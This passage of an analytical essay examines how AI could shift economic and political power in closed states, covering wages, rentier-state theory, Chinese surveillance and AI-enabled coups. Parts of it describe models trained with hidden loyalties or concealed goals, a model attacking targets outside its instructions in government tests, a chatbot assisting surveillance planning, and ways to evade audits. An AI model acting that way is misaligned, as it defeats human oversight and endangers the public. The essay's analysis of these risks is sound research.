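| People's wages, in total | 60.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Income from capital | 40.0 | 60.6 | 159.2 |
| Income from AI | 0 | 45.5 | 215.0 |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 30% | 6% |

If capital (K) grows in step with the total number of human and AI workers (L + M), capital per worker stays the same, and so does the wage. Output rises to 200 with 10 AI workers and to 1,000 with 90, while people's total wages stay at 60, so their share of output still falls to 30% and then 6%. The fall in wages therefore comes from assuming that capital is fixed, and the fall in people's share comes from assuming that AI can replace people completely.

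*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) relaxes the assumption of complete replacement by using a finite elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to people when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people. The table assumes an infinite elasticity. More AI lowers people's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but with capital fixed and the exponents used here, it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above 2.5. The paper's baseline elasticity is 2, at which a 10% increase in AI raises wages by about 0.35% and lowers people's share by about 1%. Nobody knows what the elasticity will be for future AI.

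Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar result by dividing work into small tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the economy becomes more productive, and fall once it has taken over many. If capital can grow, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, but they collapse regardless once AI can do every task. A government that owns the AI controls much of that investment. If it spends its AI income on factories and equipment that people use, wages can hold up. If it spends the income on weapons or palaces, the result is closer to the fixed-capital case, where wages eventually fall.

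Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, rejects the premise that labour's share will fall and advises policymakers not to change taxes on that assumption. But the argument concerns the tax base of countries such as the United States, where workers can use AI themselves.

Goods become cheaper to make, but buyers may get little of the saving. Suppose a private workshop makes a coat for $100 and a state factory with AI makes it for $40. If every workshop could use AI, competition would push the price towards $40. If only the state can, it can charge $95, take the whole market and keep most of the gain. The workshop's owner and workers then lose income. State hospitals and tax offices might serve people better and faster, but only if the government spends the money on improving them.

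The state's revenue rises sharply, and a much smaller share of it comes from people's work. If the state owns all the AI and taxes other income at 30%, its revenue rises from 30 to 77 and then to 270. The share from wage taxes falls from 60% to 18%, and then to less than 3%.

### Whether exclusion can leave people poorer than before

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that wages would fall. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, studies a future in which AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. Each person's wage ends up no higher than the cost of the compute that would replace them, and wages shrink towards zero as a share of income. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. An efficient economy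 must therefore value their work at least that highly.

A population that the state shuts out of AI already lives in such a zone. On this argument, the ban alone would leave people no poorer than they were before AI. But Restrepo points out that the argument assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the state's data centres and factories need the same land, energy and machines as everybody else, the state can take those resources from people or bid up their price.

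Restrepo adds that people also own land and other scarce inputs, and that wages plus the income from those inputs would still rise. In the table, too, wages and capital income together rise from 100 to 106 and then to 183. A family that owns a farm or a share in a factory could gain more in capital income than it loses in wages. In North Korea, where the state owns nearly all the land and industry, most of the 159 units of capital income would go to the state, and people would be left with little more than their 24 units of wages.

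### Filtered AI for the public

Workers' incomes are much higher if they control the same AI themselves. Suppose each of the 10 workers owns one AI worker. Output is again 151.6, but the workers now receive the income from the AI as well as their wages. Their total income is 91, compared with 45.5 when only the state has AI. That is 52% more than they earned before AI. The state, taxing all income at 30%, collects 45 instead of 77, so a ruler has a financial reason to keep the AI as well as political ones.

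In practice people would rent a chatbot rather than own one. If hundreds of licensed services compete for users, as in China, the price stays low and users keep most of the gain. If the state runs the only service, it can raise the price and take back much of the gain. Private firms that use AI also compete with each other, so their prices should fall. Public services improve when teachers and nurses use chatbots at work, even if the government does nothing else.

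Filtering does workers little harm if it blocks only politics, since few of them need to ask about forbidden subjects to write an invoice or repair a pump. It does more harm in journalism, law and history.

### Who gains from access now

Studies suggest that access to AI makes many workers more productive. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That group took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated its work about 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones solved about 30% more.

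Both studies used models that are now several years old and measured output rather than pay. A worker who writes 40% faster earns more only if the employer shares the gain or the worker can take a better offer elsewhere. Both are less likely in a closed state where the government is the main employer. The studies are better evidence of the harm a ban does. If inexperienced workers gain most from AI, a ban probably does the most harm to people who have few other ways to learn.

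Use of generative AI differs widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, based on anonymous data from Microsoft software and adjusted for its market share. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore and 48.6% in Norway. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) puts it at 31.3% in the United States and 17.8% worldwide. Think Digital's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that in the second half of 2025 it was 24.7% in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones, and was growing almost twice as fast in the richer group.

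Income explains part of the difference in AI use between countries. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7% more. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Where it does hold, it may mean only that rich countries take up AI sooner, not that AI is making them richer.

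These figures are of little use for studying the most closed states. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's estimates are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Website and app data would probably also miss people who run a model offline.

The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that grew rich on oil and censors its internet, has the highest rate of AI use in the world by Microsoft's measure. Evidently, a ruler with oil money can be happy for people to use AI. But most residents are foreigners who came to work, many of them in offices, and the government wants to attract more. Few other closed states depend on foreign talent in this way.

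### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a ruler who lives on AI income may stop spending money on people. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can remove a government by voting or revolting. Schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, so they pay for themselves through taxes. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that return disappears. In their example, parents may still want a human teacher, but the state no longer has an economic reason to pay for the school.

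The argument borrows from research on rentier states, which get most of their income from sources that do not depend on their people's work, such as oil. Many have poor citizens despite great wealth. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and army, and AI could replace them.

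Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide similar shares elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also expects that elites who no longer need workers will have an incentive to undo public education and no incentive to fund a basic income, though he presents the worst version of this as an unlikely extreme. He explains the origins of government welfare differently, arguing that industrial countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions. If so, a government may share its wealth because it fears its people, even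 when it no longer needs their work.

### When oil rulers shared

Oil has not always harmed citizens. Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 per inhabitant, and Norwegians are among the world's best-educated and longest-lived people. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and Drago and Laine rightly treat this as a reason not to expect the same result elsewhere.

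Autocracies also vary widely in how much their people benefit from resource income. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly more than $8,000 of oil and other resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

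Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s left-wing rebels tried to overthrow Oman's government, and the sultan responded with schools and clinics as well as soldiers. To test the idea more widely, they took oil-rich countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to take over the central government and compared each one with a weighted mix of oil-rich countries that faced no such threat. They chose the weights so that each country and its mix had similar records beforehand. Over the next 15 years, access to health care and education became more equal in the threatened countries, and secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

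Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country. Threats in countries without oil, whose rulers had less money to give away, did not have it either. The effect seems to come from left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, but there were too few other movements to be sure. Rulers used more violence against their people at the same time, so welfare did not replace repression.

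This study supports the intelligence curse less than Drago and Laine suggest. They quote its prediction that oil rulers will enrich a small circle when nobody threatens them, but Eibl and Hertog assume this in their theory and write that their method cannot test it. Many other studies find worse health and schooling in oil states, but most of them compare countries with the same GDP per person. Oil raises GDP without itself improving health or schooling, so these studies compare oil states with countries that became rich by educating their people. The few studies that avoid this problem found that oil improved people's lives on average.

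### What carries over from oil to AI

For AI to give a state income that does not depend on its people, the state would have to own the AI, and the AI would have to do much of the country's work. No country meets either condition in 2026. Carvalho notes that current AI automates thinking more than physical work. A poor country with many farmers, miners and builders would therefore need its workers for longer than a rich one, and it would stop needing its office workers first.

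Oil states sell their oil to foreigners, but a country whose AI trails the frontier has little to sell abroad, so it has to turn AI into goods. To sell those goods at home, it needs customers with money, which is a reason not to impoverish them. But if it wants weapons, data centres and more factories, it can use the output itself. Drago and Laine think an economy could eventually run mostly this way, with companies and states trading land, energy and robots among themselves.

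AI income may also be less secure than it appears. AI doesn't run out like oil, but the chips it runs on fail and become obsolete, and Iran, Russia and North Korea can't make advanced ones. A government that depends on foreign chips has some reason to keep its people educated in case the supply stops.

The threat from opponents is the condition in Eibl and Hertog's research that carries over least well. Drago and Laine object that a government can take back welfare it granted out of fear, and that AI surveillance would let it find opponents before they organised. Oman is evidence against the first objection, because its government still provides good public services even though the left-wing movements there had almost disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare lasts because cutting it gives opponents something to rally around. But that explanation also depends on people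 being able to organise, so the surveillance objection is stronger, and stronger still if AI replaces the soldiers and officials whom a government now has to keep loyal.

### Benefits without access

People who never use a model can still gain a lot from AI. A new medicine works equally well in patients without internet access, and a closed country can often import medicines that foreign laboratories designed with AI. Cheaper food and clothes or cash payments could help too. In the example with 90 AI workers, people lost 36 units of wages and the state gained 215 units of AI income. The state could make up the whole loss with about a sixth of that income.

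Rulers may have selfish reasons to share wealth. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. A ruler trying to avoid conflict would therefore share a lot or nothing. Payments directly to people prevent conflict more effectively than payments to regional governments.

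Yet most of these benefits last only as long as the government wants them to. In 2010 Iran cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying each person 45,500 tomans a month instead. The payment stayed the same for over a decade while prices rose several-fold, so it lost most of its value without any decision to end it. In 2016 the governor of Alaska vetoed about half of the dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

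| Benefit | Can the state take it back? | Can it do so for one person? |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine that someone has already had | No | No |
| Cheaper goods from state factories | Yes, by raising prices | Only if people buy with a ration card or ID |
| AI diagnosis in state hospitals | Yes | Yes, if patients register by name |
| Monthly cash payments | Yes, or it can let inflation erode them | Yes |
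| Shares in AI companies | Yes, by seizing them | Yes |

Benefits tied to a person's identity are the most useful to a ruler who wants obedience. A government could stop a critic's AI dividend as Iran cuts off critics' SIM cards. Benefits are also easier to withdraw if the state is the only supplier and loses nothing by withdrawing them. A government that needs healthy workers is hurt by closing clinics, but one whose factories run on AI is hurt much less. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that abundance is enough, and in *The Intelligence Curse* they advise people to worry about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power".

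Ownership would make people's gains from AI harder to take back. Korinek and Lockwood list policies governments could adopt before AI replaces much human work, including a public fund that invests in AI and a scheme that gives everyone a stake in AI companies. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Under any of these policies, people would have a legal right to the income instead of relying on the government's generosity. But that right would protect them only if a court could enforce it against the government, and no court in Iran or North Korea can.

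## What happens to the balance of power between rulers and ruled

A court can enforce a right against the government only if officials and police carry out its orders. Rulers depend on the same people. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an order, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income. If AI did these people's work, a ruler could manage without their cooperation.

### Why refusal works

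In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Civilians can refuse too. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of Ghana in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers who had seized power there handed the country back to a more democratic government because so many people disliked their rule.

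Davidson uses *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh, to explain how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Most want to avoid fighting their own colleagues and to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to believe it and go along with the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the rest dislike the plot, as long as they don't know that the others dislike it too.

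Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through five people, each with a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is 0.8^5, or 33%. If machines that always obey replace three of them, the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64%. The real effect is probably larger, because one person's refusal encourages the next person to refuse, and the machines may have replaced the person who would have refused first.

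### What AI would have to do to replace them

Soldiers are the hardest to replace with machines. A robot soldier would have to move through a city, tell a rioter from a bystander, hold buildings for weeks and stay in working order. Drones already do much of the watching and killing in wars, but people supply them, launch them and occupy the ground. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to buy and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

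A ruler may not need to replace the whole army. Davidson said on AXRP that having 10% of an automated force secretly loyal to one person could be enough, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Facial recognition already helps police find people, but arrests still take officers. Officials are the closest to being replaced by AI, because much of their work is reading and writing. The strongest models succeed only about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, so a tax office would still need people to check the results.

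The earlier wage formula can also show how much a strike would reduce output. Suppose 10 people work with a fixed amount of capital. Without AI, a strike by all of them stops production. If the state also has 10 AI workers, the strike cuts output by 34%, from 151.6 to 100. With 90 AI workers, it cuts output by only 6%, from 398 to 374. The formula assumes that AI can do every job. In practice, a few hundred people who run the power stations could still stop everything, including the AI.

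| Group | How it can refuse | What AI would have to do | How near in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Hold fire or change sides | Fight and hold ground without people | Far off; drones still need crews |
| Police | Ignore orders or warn suspects | Find people and arrest them | Does part of the finding, not the arrests |
| Officials | Delay, leak or resign | Run offices with little supervision | Closest, but people still check the work |
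| Workers | Strike | Do most of the country's work, including physical work | Some office tasks, little physical work |
| Taxpayers | Hide income | Earn most of the state's revenue | No state lives on AI income |

### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition there. It matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, taken from a global database of news reports, with records of almost 3 million government contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software.

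The first analysis followed each prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and its surroundings, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), or about 18 incidents, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

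Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers focused on unrest driven by the weather. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted where unrest would break out, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The weather is unlikely to affect police contracts except through unrest, so extra purchases after weather-driven unrest were probably a response to it. With this method, the effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

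It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in prefectures where police already had more AI and in those where they had less. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect, so the result probably comes from policing and not from generally better local government.

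Police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and more of their new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence of AI replacing some of a ruler's staff, though the change was in recruitment and the departments still had officers. The firms selling the AI gained too. Within two years of their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they were producing about 49% more software, including products for private customers, and were about three times as likely to start exporting.

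The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before chatbots became common and cover local incidents, few of which threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The study shows that surveillance AI can make protest rarer, a much smaller effect than making a regime secure.

Surveillance could make a ruler more willing to share other kinds of AI. In the earlier example, a ruler accepted public access to AI only if it added no more than 0.75 percentage points to his yearly risk of losing power. He would refuse access that added a full point, but if police AI cut that added risk by a quarter, to 0.75 points, he could accept it. China has both dense surveillance and hundreds of public chatbots, which fits this reasoning, though one country is not enough to prove it.

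Later work is more doubtful about how much a regime gains. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a system that predicts threats needs a cut-off, just as a chatbot's question filter does, and that any cut-off creates a weakness. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who would organise a protest. A low cut-off might catch 900 of them but also flag 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 people. A high one might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 600 organisers. The article says rulers swing between the two, tightening control until people are angry and then abruptly loosening it, and gives China as the example. However, a better model would reduce both errors, and a regime may not much mind false alarms, since arresting innocent people frightens others.

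PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise argues that autocracies do not simply benefit from AI, and that the effects depend on a country's institutions, its civil society and how it uses the technology.

General-purpose chatbots may give smaller police forces some of the planning skill that China built up over years. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), the model complied with 11 of 12 prompts that combined several surveillance methods. One answer described how a non-democratic government could coordinate surveillance, targeted messages and predictive policing to weaken a protest movement, for example by spreading rumours about its leaders. The test was small, and most secret police already know how to spread rumours. The balance of power would change more if AI also carried out such plans.

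### When a few people have much stronger AI

A Forethought paper considers a more extreme case, in which AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. It says many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within 5 or 10 years, though there is broad disagreement. The paper argues that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could then seize control of a country with very few human supporters.

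Some researchers expect access to the best AI to narrow in stages. Rising costs could leave only a few developers, or a government could merge them into a single project. Once AI can do AI research, the first developer to use it for that might pull far ahead. Inside that developer, fewer people would have access to the full model, because management would restrict its dangerous skills and need fewer human researchers. An executive could demand an unrestricted version for productivity, or a president could demand one for national security. Their opponents might not know how capable it was, since no law when the researchers wrote required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

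The restricted releases of 2026 were much milder than this. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several large companies and a British government body, so no one person had it alone. But the American government influenced who could use the newest models, which puts part of the decision under one executive.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- A leader orders a coup from systems that the military designed to obey him.
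- A developer trains a hidden loyalty into systems that the army then buys.
- Someone with far stronger hacking tools takes control of the army's machines.
- A small group secretly builds its own robot force, with no human workers who might expose it.

In the first three, the army must already widely use autonomous weapons. The fourth requires factories that a small group could hide, which is hard to imagine with today's technology.

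#### Why democracies are exposed

Long-standing democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Such a leader normally has to contend with courts, parliaments and rival politicians who have their own resources, and he needs many supporters who find his actions justifiable. Exclusive access to strong AI would give him an advantage over these opponents, and AI officials would let him manage with fewer supporters.

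Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow the president's instructions. Such robots would lack a human soldier's reluctance to break the law, unless their designers had trained them to refuse illegal orders.

Some of the administrative conditions that help authoritarian rule already exist in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including licence plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found the same features that help authoritarian rule under both types of government, though its authors had expected large differences. These features include police use of records collected by other government offices, and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. Six systems with good public documentation cannot show how common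 these features are, but the finding about human checks matters for any safeguard that relies on an official approving what the AI proposes.

### Sharing access among independent bodies

Forethought recommends, among other safeguards, that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access to them. For example, if a legislature's investigators had the same model as the president's staff, they could use it to find illegal orders in a long decree or hidden spending in a budget. The company could let them use the model without handing over the weights, but they would need proof that it was the same version the president had.

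| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a determined leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies have the strongest models | One group having them alone | Keep back the newest version, or fill the bodies with loyalists |
| The army buys AI from several suppliers | One developer or hacker controlling every machine | Stop buying from suppliers whose models refuse orders |
| Developers train models to refuse illegal orders | A coup by direct command | Invent a legal justification that the model accepts |
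| Outsiders audit models and training data | Hidden loyalties | Restrict the auditors, or use AI that is better at hiding than theirs is at finding |
| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | A coup from the top | Claim emergency powers |

Using several AI suppliers protects a country from a company head who has trained a hidden loyalty into a model, but it also lets a president drop any company that refuses him, as Trump tried to do with Anthropic. A supplier's refusal protects the public only if the other suppliers also refuse or the law forbids that use.

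Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that he could not remove some of them alone and that leaders are less likely to attempt a coup without a clear opportunity. The argument is reasonable for democracies, where courts and parliaments can object while a leader is still removing the limits on his power. It offers little to Iranians or North Koreans, who have no independent bodies to share the AI with, and Forethought's recommendations are meant for democracies.

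Even if a dozen independent institutions had the model, the public might still wait a year for it, for example because it makes hacking easy. The public would then depend on those institutions to disagree with one another, as it already does with courts and parliaments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that many parties within and across countries should have frontier AI, and that democratic countries should divide data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves. Dividing these would make it hard for any one country to shut the others out, but it would not stop a government from withholding AI from its own people.

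### Who loses inside the elite

A dictator also has to satisfy his ruling coalition, which often includes generals, security chiefs, provincial governors and the managers of state firms. Fortune (2026) explains that a leader who fails to appease strong elites risks a coup. Opening up the country can anger these elites, because it empowers business people and opposition politicians who might later replace them. Cracking down on the opposition reassures them. Coalition members may therefore want a ban on public AI even more than the ruler does.

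But insiders should also fear the ruler's own AI. A security chief is valuable because he runs an organisation that the ruler can't run without him. If AI does the organisation's work, the ruler can dismiss him and keep the organisation. Suppose 20 insiders each receive 5 units of income a year, and ordinary people receive 1. If AI lets the ruler manage with 5 insiders, and nobody knows which 5 he will keep, each has a 25% chance of receiving 5 and a 75% chance of receiving 1, an average of 2. An insider who expects this would do better to back a rival who could credibly promise him 3.

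Insiders can act on this only while the ruler still needs them. Once an AI system commands the police, the former police chief has no more power than anybody else. A ruler who understands this would automate one organisation at a time, so that most insiders felt safe at each step. They would have to trust each other enough to object early, which is difficult if AI is reading their messages. In Iran some journalists lost their privileged internet lines during the war, a small example of how quickly a ruler can withdraw an insider's access.

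A coalition whose members could agree would probably insist that each ministry have its own AI, independent of the ruler's. This would resemble Forethought's safeguard, but without democracy. It would protect the insiders from the ruler, but the public would benefit only if the insiders needed its support against him.

Automation would also make rulers depend on new insiders, who train the models, maintain the data centres and decide which instructions take priority. A ruler who replaced 10,000 officers with machines might depend on 50 engineers, any of whom could alter the system or sell it to a rival. Forethought expects AI to do this work eventually, but until then the engineers would not necessarily be more obedient than the officers were.

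### Why AI might weaken a dictator

Authoritarian states rely on loyalty to the party, the nation or the leader, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that machines can only simulate that loyalty. AI also crosses borders easily, so foreign agents can attack a state's systems from anywhere.

For routine work, a ruler can reasonably ignore whether an AI system's loyalty is sincere as long as it obeys. But nobody has been able to test fully how it would behave in a coup, with several people claiming to be in charge and giving conflicting orders. In recent simulations by the British government, OpenAI's Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions. Those tests concerned hacking, and developers may solve the problem, but a dictator who gave such a system control of his police today would still be taking a serious risk.

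A ruler may also not know whose instructions his AI system was trained to follow. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until a particular moment, although Forethought says that today's versions are basic and easy to detect. A security service that runs a foreign open-weight model has no access to the developer's training data and may lack the skill to check for a hidden instruction. Foreign chip suppliers could also gradually cut off hardware for the AI systems of Iran, Russia or North Korea. A foreign government that supplied both the chips and the models would gain some of the influence that the ruler's own people had lost.

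The other danger is the large number of redundant and angry citizens that *Algorithmic A-Legality* foresees. They would have more reason and time to protest, but their strikes would have less effect. A ruler who had 90 AI workers for every 10 people could ignore a strike, but he would still need somebody willing to stop a crowd outside his palace. Human soldiers might refuse, because many would have relatives in the crowd.

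### What each side depends on

The argument that AI will strengthen rulers depends most on machines replacing soldiers. Surveillance can make unrest rarer, and AI officials can make it matter less when human officials refuse orders, but a ruler who still needs human soldiers can lose their loyalty. The machines would also have to obey in a crisis, and the ruler's opponents would have to have nothing comparable. As of 2026, only the claim about surveillance has good evidence behind it. The rest is a forecast, but it is reasonable to prepare for it because a country would find it very hard to restore the old balance of power once its army no longer needed people.

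The argument that AI will weaken rulers depends on three conditions. The first is that AI remains hard to control, which is true now, though companies and governments are spending heavily to change it. The second is that foreign suppliers are willing to cut a ruler off, which matters less for China because it makes some of its own chips and has strong models of its own. The third is that angry citizens can win over soldiers, which they could not do if the soldiers were machines, however many people were out of work.

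The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. If AI replaces clerks and analysts well before infantry, as seems likely, a government that uses it widely would for a time have many unemployed, educated people and an army that still came from their families. That would be dangerous for the ruler, who would have good reason to pay for schools, clinics and pensions, as the sultan of Oman did when rebels threatened him. He would have less reason to keep paying once he no longer needed human soldiers.
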